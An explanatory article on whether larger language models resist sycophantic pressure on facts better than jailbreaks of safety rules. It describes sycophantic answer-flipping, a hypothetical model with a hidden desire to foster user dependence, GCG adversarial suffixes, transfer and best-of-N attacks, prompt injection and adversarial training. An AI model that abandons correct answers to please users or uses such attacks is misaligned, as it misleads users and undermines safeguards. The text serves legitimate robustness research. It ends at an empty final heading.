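# Do larger language models defend facts better than safety rules? Comparing two kinds of adversarial robustness across scale

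## Two ways a language model can be pushed off course

A language model, the kind of program behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. Its adversarial robustness is how reliably it keeps its ordinary behaviour when someone tries to make it behave differently. In some tests, an attacker tries to get a false answer from a model that normally gives the true one. In others, the attacker tries to get a harmful answer that the model normally withholds. Models have grown enormously in recent years, but growth may not help equally in both cases. Larger models might defend facts better than they defend safety rules.

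Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user objects that it is surely Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. In another conversation, a user asks for help forging a doctor's prescription, and the model declines. The user then rewords the request to make its purpose less obvious, and the model complies. In both cases, the model first behaved as its developers wanted, then changed its response after one more message from the user.

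Dropping Canberra is a sycophantic flip, in which the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one because the user disagrees. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "sycophancy" more broadly, for any tendency to flatter or validate users, even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information. The reworded prescription request is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. A chat product may also run separate filters that block harmful requests or answers, so an attack that fails against the product might still have worked on the model alone.

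### How a model learns facts and refusals

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most of what a model can state about the world enters these numbers during pre-training, the first and most expensive stage. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "the capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11. The procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The parameters come to encode the fact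 about Canberra, without anyone entering it directly, because encoding it makes a good deal of text easier to predict.

This penalty depends on how well the model predicts what people write, and people write false things. If a fair number of them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicts their sentences well has to give Sydney some probability too. The result can be an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often state it in the training text. This can happen without a user pushing for the false answer. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong, tests for these errors.

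Refusals come mostly from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They may train it on example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Another model can replace the human raters. The part of post-training that aims to make the model safer, called safety training, often includes adversarial training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial training as a loop of attacking the model, collecting the inputs on which it fails, training it on those inputs paired with the correct behaviour, and attacking again.

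The division between the two stages is rough. Pre-training text is full of moral opinion and argument, so it exposes a model to many judgements about forgery before anyone trains it to refuse. Developers also filter some harmful material out of that text beforehand. Post-training, in turn, can improve accuracy, for example by rewarding a model for mathematical answers that a program can check. It can also reduce accuracy, because training too hard for human approval can make a model sycophantic, as Bengio and colleagues note. The stage that teaches a model to refuse the forged prescription may therefore also teach it to abandon its correct answer about Canberra.

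### What the measurements count

Robustness is how often a model keeps the correct behaviour it shows without pressure when someone tries to change it. The attack success rate is how often an attack replaces that correct behaviour with the behaviour the attacker wants. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly without an attack, which gives it a clean accuracy of 90 percent. If an attack then changes 180 of those 900 answers to the attacker's wrong ones, the attack success rate is 20 percent and the model's robustness is 80 percent.

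Papers use different denominators to calculate robustness. Howe and colleagues define it as the share of the whole attacked set that the model still gets right, which in this example would be 720 out of 1,000, or 72 percent. That figure combines the model's accuracy before the attack with how well it resisted the attack. Larger models usually have higher clean accuracy, so the choice of denominator can change how steep a trend across model sizes looks.

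A "larger" model can mean one with more parameters or one trained with more compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8 × 10²² operations. Training the same model on ten times as much text would take ten times the compute without changing the number of parameters.

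Capability, a model's general performance on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, is distinct from both quantities. Bengio and colleagues report that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone. A small model can also learn by imitating a larger one's outputs. So a small recent model may outperform a larger, older one, and it has probably had more safety training. A chart that orders models by release date can therefore show robustness improving for reasons that have little to do with size.

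Most benchmark scores rise as models get larger, but some fall, which is called inverse scaling. Imitative falsehoods are one way this could happen, since a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the popular errors in it. Divergence between facts and safety rules means a difference between the scale trends of the two kinds of robustness that remains under comparable pressure. The pressure must be comparable because a user who objects once exerts far less of it than an attacker with a large attack budget, meaning many attempts or much compute to use on a single item.

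### Why anyone expects a difference

The comparison is interesting largely because people disagree about how AI systems will behave as they become more capable. One side holds that reality keeps correcting false beliefs but that nothing comparable corrects bad values. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that when a system has a wrong belief, it makes wrong predictions, and training repairs whatever produced them. But he argues that training does not correct a wrong goal if it recommends the same actions as the intended goal in the training cases, and that a great many goals fit those cases.

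A more recent essay from Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of models, extends this to what happens after training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that has learned from faulty data to start its answers to logarithm problems with the digit 2. Eventually the model uses such an answer in a larger task, such as writing code that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The code performs badly, so the model looks for the fault and redoes the calculation without the habit. In a second scenario, training for niceness has also left a model with a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may well notice this desire, but the desire doesn't break any code, so the model can judge it only by its other current desires.

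In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) states the conclusion as a general claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. To generalize is to keep working in situations unlike the training cases, and alignment is how well what a system pursues matches what people want it to pursue. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, so Soares expects systems to develop good capabilities from many starting points. He sees no similar convergence for goals. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction and gave humans hunger and sexual desire. Once humans could reason abstractly, they kept those desires but invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

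Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argued the reverse. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. The reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning is often just a small addition to a large language model, which suggests to Millidge that scoring is the easy part. A judge can also easily be cautious by treating anything doubtful as bad, whereas an agent has to explore to get something done. And people write about their values constantly, so a model learns to understand them well from ordinary text. If this is right, a larger model should become better at recognising requests it ought to refuse, and refusals might hold up about as well as facts do, or better.

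Steven Byrnes's review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it. The argument that reality corrects false beliefs fits today's language models less neatly than its examples suggest. During pre-training, the correction comes from text, which can itself be false, so models learn imitative falsehoods. In conversation there may be no outside correction, only a user who asserts something false. A person who recognizes a mistake can drop the belief permanently, but the models available when Byrnes wrote could keep such a correction only until the conversation ended. Some subjects also lack reliable checks. A program can check a chess position or a formal proof, but nothing as reliable checks a claim in macroeconomics or law.

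Neither original post makes a forecast about jailbreaks. Soares expects the failure to come at a future "sharp left turn", when a system begins to work well far outside its training conditions, and he expects scores on alignment tests to improve before then. A finding that larger models refuse more reliably would therefore be consistent with his view. Millidge concedes that a reward model that generalizes well may still have weak points that strong optimization could find. A model can represent human values accurately in nearly every ordinary case and still fail on an input that an attacker has searched for.

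*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) summarises earlier work that attributes jailbreaks to two causes: doing the task can conflict with obeying the safety constraint, and safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. For example, a model may read a language well even though it hardly appeared in the model's refusal examples. As models become more capable, new gaps could therefore open faster than safety training closes them. This explanation assumes nothing about what the model values. But developers can also broaden safety training, so whether the gaps grow or shrink has to be measured.

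### Refusal as evidence about values

A model's refusal of a request is only limited evidence of the values behind it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new inputs. One model might decline the forged prescription because it represents the harm that would follow, while another might decline because the wording resembles requests from its training. Both would score the same on a test that uses familiar wording. Evan Hubinger (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* between behaving well in situations that people can check and behaving well for the right reasons.

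A successful jailbreak can likewise have two causes. The model may have failed to understand that the reworded request was harmful, which greater capability might fix, or it may have recognised the harm and complied anyway. The attack success rate does not distinguish between these cases.

A model that switches its answer from Canberra to Sydney when a user objects may still have the correct information, and may give the right answer in a fresh conversation. The failure is in its willingness to stand by that answer when someone is displeased, which looks more like a value than a piece of knowledge. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* uses sycophancy towards the people who rate answers as its example of a flaw that training for niceness might introduce. If sycophancy is a flaw in values, the correction argument gives no reason to expect sycophantic flips to become rarer with scale,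 because nothing outside the model corrects its values. The argument's prediction that knowledge becomes more robust applies more directly to errors in what the model has learned about the world. Even there, imitative falsehoods are a difficult case, because the model learned them from the text that should correct them.

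## Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose one research group finds that larger models give up fewer correct answers under pressure, and another finds that larger models are as easy to jailbreak as small ones. These results would show that the two kinds of robustness scale differently only if the groups had tested their models in comparable ways. In practice, the groups would probably differ in which failures they counted, how hard they pushed the models, how they ranked the models by size and how they decided whether an attack had worked. Each of these choices can change how steeply robustness appears to rise or fall with model size.

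### Which failures to count

A fair comparison should score only the items that each model handled correctly before the attack, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) do in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Counting every wrong answer after an objection as a failure would confuse lack of knowledge with lack of robustness. Suppose a small model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, a large one answers 90 percent correctly, and each abandons a fifth of its correct answers when the user objects. The small model would then be right on 48 percent of questions and the large one on 72 percent, even though they resisted equally well.

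Under this rule, models of different sizes are tested on different items. In one of Howe and colleagues' tests, a model with 0.5 billion parameters refused about 56 percent of harmful questions before any attack, and a model with 14 billion refused 98 percent. The small model is therefore attacked on only about half of the questions, perhaps the most obviously harmful ones, while the large model is attacked on nearly all of them. Scoring only the items that every model handles correctly before the attack avoids this problem, but it also discards the hard items.

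A single correct answer is also weak evidence that the model gives that answer reliably. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model that answers correctly 70 percent of the time may change its answer without any pressure. *Not One Belief* (2026) controls for this by comparing pushback with asking the question again. The equivalent for safety rules is to repeat the harmful request unchanged.

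When a user challenges a wrong answer, the model may correct it, so a change in overall accuracy mixes corrections with sycophantic flips. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives the break-even point as c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of correct answers it abandons. Pushback raises accuracy when the model's initial accuracy is below that point and lowers it when initial accuracy is above. If c is 30 percent and k is 10 percent, the break-even point is 75 percent. A model that starts at 60 percent accuracy would then gain 6 points, and one that starts at 90 percent would lose 6 points. These results would look like inverse scaling, even though both models abandon correct answers at the same rate.

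Safety tests have a similar problem when the requests are not really harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, which models had answered 31 to 52 percent of the time without any attack. One request was for an explanation of how adult websites sell subscriptions. The reviewers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

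### How hard the attacker tries

An average-case test estimates how often a model fails on typical inputs, such as ordinary users' objections. A worst-case test searches for any input within the attacker's reach that makes the model fail. A company needs the average case if it wants to know how often its chatbot will mislead customers, and something close to the worst case if it is worried about one determined person extracting dangerous instructions. A search can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found, so a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

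The mildest common test is a single scripted objection, but the pressure it applies varies with the script. The sycophancy benchmark SycEval has four levels of objection, from a plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that naming a specific answer in the objection raised the share of replies that agreed with the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. They also moved the instruction to reply with only a letter from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this made one small model give in 19 points more often and another about 8 points less often. A detail of the script can therefore change which model looks more robust.

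A fixed list of attack prompts is easy to run and repeat, but it can't adapt to the model's defences. An adaptive attacker reads each reply and revises the next attempt, or uses the model's internals to guide a search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 published defences it tested. In their original evaluations, most of those defences had attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks also do much better than fixed ones at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one model with 4 billion parameters, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average across defences, compared with 41.8 percent for the best adaptive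 attack.

Even an attacker who learns nothing from the replies can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1 percent and N = 100, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that did not account for the number of attempts. One jailbreak method had scored 89 percent and another 31 percent, but the higher score was based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the lower score on only one. At 392 attempts, a 1 percent chance per attempt becomes a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

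The formula applies to one item at a time, and putting an average p into it can give the wrong answer. Suppose half the items have p = 2 percent and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 1 percent, but at N = 100 the attacker succeeds on only 43 percent of items, and no number of attempts would raise that above 50 percent. The spread of p across items therefore matters as much as its average. It can also reverse a ranking of attacks, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They compared random changes to spelling and capitalization with adversarial suffixes written by a trained model. The random changes worked less often on the first attempt but had overtaken the suffixes by the fifteenth. With this kind of spread, the share of items on which the attacker has not yet succeeded can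 fall roughly as a power of N.

The number of attempts is only part of an attack budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario. When rewriting could use up to 25 responses per request and the fictional scenario only one, their success rates were 64 and 32 percent. When each could use at most five, the rates were 16 percent for rewriting and 66 percent for the fictional scenario. The change also cut the number of separate starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. Rewriting also needs extra model calls to produce and check each new version, so an equal number of responses does not mean equal computation.

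### What "larger" means

The cleanest comparison uses models of different sizes from one family, with the same training data and post-training. Pythia, a family built for research, comes close. Its ten models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens. Training compute still rises with parameter count, so even comparing these models can't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more compute.

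Results from Qwen2.5, a more capable family from Alibaba, are harder to interpret. Alibaba trained these models on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as Pythia's, and has not released the data. Larger models generated much of that text, and Howe and colleagues suspect this is one reason robustness differs less between sizes in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Unlike Pythia, the Qwen2.5 versions that follow instructions have also had safety training. A chart that plots both families by parameter count would mix these differences with the effect of size.

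Training compute also reflects the amount of data, but the usual estimate covers only pre-training. Developers can use a little more compute after pre-training to greatly change how a model refuses requests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models by capability rather than size, using their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and their resistance to attacks from a public competition. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, describes the trend as positive but slight. The models also differed in how much their developers had invested in defences, so the weak correlation does not show how greater capability would affect robustness if the defences stayed the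 same.

Release date is the least informative measure of size. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on one system, and more than 7 hours on the other. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including better safety training and separate programs that monitor conversations. Products usually have no comparable monitor for sycophantic flips, so comparing whole products could show a divergence that the underlying models don't have.

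### Who judges success

A program can grade multiple-choice factual questions almost without error by comparing the model's chosen letter with the correct one. Deciding whether a response gives harmful help is harder, and researchers usually check it against a list of refusal phrases or have another language model judge it.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They tested eight attacks on three models and judged the responses in three ways. One attack translated harmful requests into languages with little training text. It succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to a program that looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent of the time according to a language model that also checked whether the response was specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, 31 neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into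 English.

Even a judge with a fixed overall accuracy can create a difference between two models. The measured success rate is

(true positive rate × a) + (false positive rate × (1 − a)),

where a is the real success rate, the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks really succeed half the time on both models and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. The 60 percent arises when the judge detects 90 percent of real successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of failures. If the judge's errors change with model size, they can produce a trend on their own.

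These errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that even if the model never gave harmful help, a judge with a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly report success on 39.5 percent of requests after 50 attempts each, and on 99.3 percent after 500.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks and found that they did little better than guessing. The sample included only responses that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that are easy to judge, so the result understates how accurate judges are in general. But flagged responses matter most for a best-of-N attack, which stops at the first one. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers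 corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before concluding that an attack worked. They also found that judges had slightly more trouble with the outputs of smaller models, which could distort a trend across sizes.

Repeating a harmful request produces some real successes as well as false positives. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model once each, without any attack, none of their three judges counted any successes. When they sent each request 100 times, the refusal-phrase test reported success on 100 percent of requests, and the other two judges reported 80 and 50 percent. An informal check by hand found about 42 percent. A test with one attempt per request would have missed this weakness, while the refusal-phrase test with 100 attempts reported more than twice the success rate found by hand.

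### How equal progress can look like divergence

Suppose a single attempt makes a small model fail 4 percent of the time and a large model 1 percent of the time, for both facts and safety rules. A researcher who raises one objection per factual question reports that failures fall from 4 percent to 1 percent. Another researcher allows 500 jailbreak attempts per harmful request and reports that failures fall from almost 100 percent to 99.3 percent. Someone who reads both papers would conclude that size helps models defend facts but hardly helps them defend safety rules. But the failure rate per attempt fell equally in both cases, and the results differ only because the second researcher allowed more attempts.

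| Attempts per item | Small model fails | Large model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 50 | 87% | 39.5% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

With 50 attempts, the same progress would look like a dramatic improvement in safety. The number of attempts an attacker needs for a 50% chance of success is a steadier measure. In this example it rises from 17 to 69, roughly the same fourfold improvement as in the single-attempt test.

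Very easy and very hard tests hide differences between models, because nearly every model scores close to 100 or 0 percent. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) address this in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* by running each item 40 times per model and estimating a difficulty for the item and an ability for the model. The model's chance of passing is 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)), where θ is its ability and β is the item's difficulty, so it passes half the time when the two are equal. Items whose difficulty is close to a model's ability give the most information about that model. Wang and colleagues build separate scales for refusing harmful requests and for resisting sycophancy, so a one-unit gain on one scale may not equal a one-unit gain on the other.

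Robustness tests differ in what the attacker targets and how much pressure the attacker applies. Some adaptive attacks target facts. *SECA* (2025) describes a search for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead the model to answer incorrectly, and *Dive into Ambiguity* (2026) applies a similar search to commonsense questions.

| Target | Ordinary pressure | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
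| Fact | A scripted objection, as in SycEval, or a question that invites a common misconception, as in TruthfulQA | A search for misleading rewordings, as in *SECA* and *Dive into Ambiguity* |
| Safety rule | A plain harmful request, or a known jailbreak from a fixed list, sent once | An optimized adversarial suffix, or an attacker who revises the prompt after each reply |

Most published work tests either facts under ordinary pressure or safety rules under adaptive pressure, which are opposite corners of this grid. Those two sets of results differ in both target and pressure. A fair test of divergence compares facts with safety rules under the same kind of pressure, on the same models and with the same attack budget.

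Before accepting a claimed trend, a reader can check:

- Did the researchers score only items that each model handled correctly before the attack, and did they compare models on the same items?
- How often did the model change its behaviour when they simply repeated the question or request?
- How many attempts did the attacker get per item, and could the attacker adapt to the model's replies?
- Does "larger" mean more parameters, more training compute, a higher benchmark score or a later release, and did data or safety training change along with it?
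- Did anyone check the judge against human labels for each model, at the number of attempts the test used?
- Are any of the rates so close to 0 or 100 percent that they would hide a real difference?

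## Adversarial suffixes and model size

A program finds an adversarial suffix by searching for text that makes one particular model fail when added to the end of a prompt. The search works against any behaviour with a measurable output, so researchers can use it to attack a refusal or an ordinary task such as sorting email. It is one of the few attacks that can test both kinds of behaviour across many model sizes.

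### How the search works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, called greedy coordinate gradient or GCG. The attacker first chooses a target output. For a harmful request, the target is just an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually carries on. The attacker then adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the request and computes the loss:

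loss = −log p(target | request + suffix).

The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the target. Pre-training uses the same kind of loss to adjust the model's parameters, but the attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the text.

The search changes one token at a time. Running the model on every possible swap would take too long, so the program computes a gradient, which estimates how much each swap would change the loss. It then runs the model on a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. The resulting suffix usually reads as gibberish.

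The program has to work backwards through all of the model's parameters, or weights, to compute the gradient. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but companies that sell access to closed models give customers only the output. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps of the search against two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters each. Suffixes made for individual requests succeeded 99 percent of the time on Vicuna and 56 percent on Llama 2, a gap that parameter count can't explain. They also searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 requests at once. On 100 new requests, it succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and 84 percent on Llama 2.

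### Why suffixes sometimes transfer

An attacker without a model's weights can search for a suffix on an open model and try it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues did this with suffixes found on Vicuna and a related model, Guanaco. Their success rates were 86.6 percent on GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2, counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked.

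These figures are weak evidence about the effect of model size. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suspect that this helped the suffixes work on OpenAI's models. They also suggest that models trained on similar text may rely on the same fragile patterns. Long searches can weaken transfer because the suffix becomes too specialised to the model it came from. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar effect between requests on a single model. Suffixes that fitted their original request poorly worked on other requests 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for those that fitted it well.

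In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. The suffixes that transferred mostly pushed the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with refusal. The smallest model, a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, was the hardest to attack with suffixes made for other requests. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion was the easiest, and a Vicuna model with 13 billion fell in between. Suffixes also transferred better from the Llama model to the Qwen model than from Qwen to Llama. Testing the effect of size therefore requires models from one family and a new suffix search on each.

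### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues met both conditions. They attacked Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. (The smallest Pythia model normally has 14 million, but replacing its output layer with one that chooses between two labels removed some.) They trained the models on up to six classification tasks, with 20,000 examples each. The seventh task, StrongREJECT, is a set of harmful questions that a model should refuse. For this task they used Qwen2.5 models that already had safety training, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

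| Task | What the model has to do | Clean accuracy, smallest and largest Pythia | Clean accuracy, smallest and largest Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Say whether an email is spam | 98.0%, 99.0% | 99.5%, 99.5% |
| IMDB | Say whether a film review is positive | 86.1%, 95.5% | 95.0%, 96.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Say whether two passwords are the same | 99.5%, 99.5% | not tested |
| WordLength | Say which of two words is longer | 87.6%, 96.0% | not tested |
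| Helpful | Pick the conversation with the more helpful assistant | 60.9%, 60.9% | 67.0%, 71.0% |
| Harmless | Pick the conversation with the more harmless assistant | 59.4%, 68.8% | 66.8%, 71.0% |
| StrongREJECT | Refuse a harmful question | not tested | 55.6%, 98.1% |

Howe and colleagues used three attacks, all of which add a suffix. The main one was GCG, which they ran separately on each item. RandomToken, the baseline, tries up to 1,280 suffixes of ten random tokens each. BEAST builds a suffix token by token without using gradients, keeping the few best partial suffixes at each step.

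The effect of model size on GCG's success depended on the task. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 124-million-parameter one. On WordLength, larger models were no more resistant, even though they were more accurate before the attack.

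The results for Qwen2.5 were equally mixed. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and there was no obvious trend on Helpful. On StrongREJECT, however, every increase in size made the attack less successful. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the other models in the study had not had.

More compute made the attacks succeed more often in a fairly regular way. If p is the attack success rate and C is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

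log(p / (1 − p)) = a log C + b,

where a and b are numbers fitted to each model and task. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and doubling the compute multiplies those odds by 2^a. If a is 1 and the attack succeeds 10 percent of the time, doubling the compute raises the rate to about 18 percent. A smaller a means the attacker gains less from extra compute.

Howe and colleagues compared model sizes by measuring attack compute as a share of each model's pre-training compute. By this measure, *a* was usually smaller for larger models, with exceptions including BEAST on Spam, where larger models did worse. Larger Pythia models also took more search steps to break. Qwen2.5 models of all sizes took a similar number, so the larger ones needed more compute to attack mainly because each step needed more.

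### Adversarial training at different sizes

The researchers then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They gradually increased the attack's search from 8 to 64 steps because a fixed attack would soon have stopped finding useful failures.

Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90 percent to under 20 percent. Further rounds brought models of every size below 5 percent, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

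Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more computation as the number of parameters grows, and a step on the largest Pythia model takes about 1,500 times as much as one on the smallest, so the larger models needed more compute overall. All sizes improved at similar rates during training, so models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not grow. Larger models may therefore have needed fewer examples largely because they were more robust to begin with.

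A real attacker may use a method that the developers did not train against. Training against GCG protected models of all sizes against the weaker BEAST attack. Training against random tokens gave less protection against GCG and helped small models more than large ones. It reduced GCG's success rate on small Pythia models from over 95 percent to under 75 percent.

When Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens from the end of the input to 90 percent of the way through, large models kept most of the protection they had gained, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model, though the researchers ran this test with only one random seed because it was expensive. Size seems to help a model cope with a slightly different attack, but even the largest model had not learned to ignore irrelevant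 text wherever it appears.

### Attack costs and defence costs

To see whether attackers or defenders benefit as both use more compute, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate against the compute used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope shows how quickly the attacker's compute must grow in proportion to the defender's. A slope of 1 means that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its compute to keep the same success rate.

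Every model in the study had a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 41 percent more compute each time the defender doubled theirs, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. If both doubled their compute, the attack would succeed more often. The slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. But the slope only compares rates of growth, not which side uses more compute in total. The vertical axis shows the compute used to attack a single input, while a developer trains a model once and the training protects it against every later attack.

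The researchers still think defence could eventually gain the advantage, because the lines for larger models are higher and further left, which means that larger models take more compute to attack for the same amount of training compute. If this trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend, even though the slope for each model stayed below 1.

How much of that shift reflects better robustness depends on the units. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a second model is four times as large but no more robust, so that after the same number of training rounds, an attacker needs the same number of steps. Each round and each step takes four times as much compute. With the same training compute, the developer can run only a quarter as many rounds, which halves the number of steps an attacker needs. Because each step takes four times as much compute, the attack takes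 twice as much overall. The larger model's line would be higher even though the model is no more robust. Measuring both training and attack compute as shares of pre-training compute removes this effect in Pythia, and Howe and colleagues plot the results both ways.

The forecast also extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that neither attackers nor defenders find better methods. Howe and colleagues note that adversarial training could require less compute if it searched a model's internal activity for failures. A better search algorithm would likewise reduce the compute an attacker needs.

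### Ordinary tasks and harm-related tasks

The effect of model size varied as much among the ordinary tasks (Spam, IMDB, PasswordMatch and WordLength) as between those tasks and the harm-related ones (Harmless and StrongREJECT). Larger models showed no benefit on WordLength, the task closest to a checkable fact, and the most consistent benefit on StrongREJECT. The results therefore don't show the steady improvement on ordinary tasks and weaker improvement on harm-related ones that we would expect if larger models defended ordinary answers better than safety rules.

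Helpful and Harmless are the best-matched pair. They come from the same collection of human preferences and have the same format. Both were tested with the same attack, which used only two search steps. The attacks on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch used ten, so their success rates can't be compared with this pair's. In Qwen2.5, larger models seemed more robust on Harmless but not clearly so on Helpful, which is again the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

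The labels for both tasks are noisy because people often disagree about which of two replies is better. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, with a 50 percent chance of guessing right. The smallest Pythia model is 59.4 percent accurate on Harmless, so about 68 percent of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. The largest is 68.8 percent accurate, so about 45 percent of its correct answers would be. Guesses are probably easier to overturn than answers the model has good reason to give. A larger model could therefore look more robust just because it guesses less, even if only initially correct answers are counted.

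None of the tasks tests whether an attack can make a model contradict something it learned in pre-training. For WordLength and PasswordMatch, everything the model needs is in the input. Harmless tests whether the model can recognise the less harmful of two conversations, not whether it refuses harmful requests. This is close to the kind of judgement Millidge expects to be easy for AI systems. A successful attack on Harmless makes the model pick the wrong conversation, but doesn't make it do anything harmful.

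StrongREJECT tests refusal, but it also differs from the other tasks in several other ways: the models write full answers, another model judges them, and only these models had safety training. The smallest model also faced fewer and probably easier questions than the largest, which would tend to hide part of the larger model's advantage. The trend may be real, but it doesn't establish whether size itself protects refusals or safety training works better on larger models. Separating the two would require giving models of each size the same adversarial training on a factual task and on refusals.

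### Larger models and reasoning models

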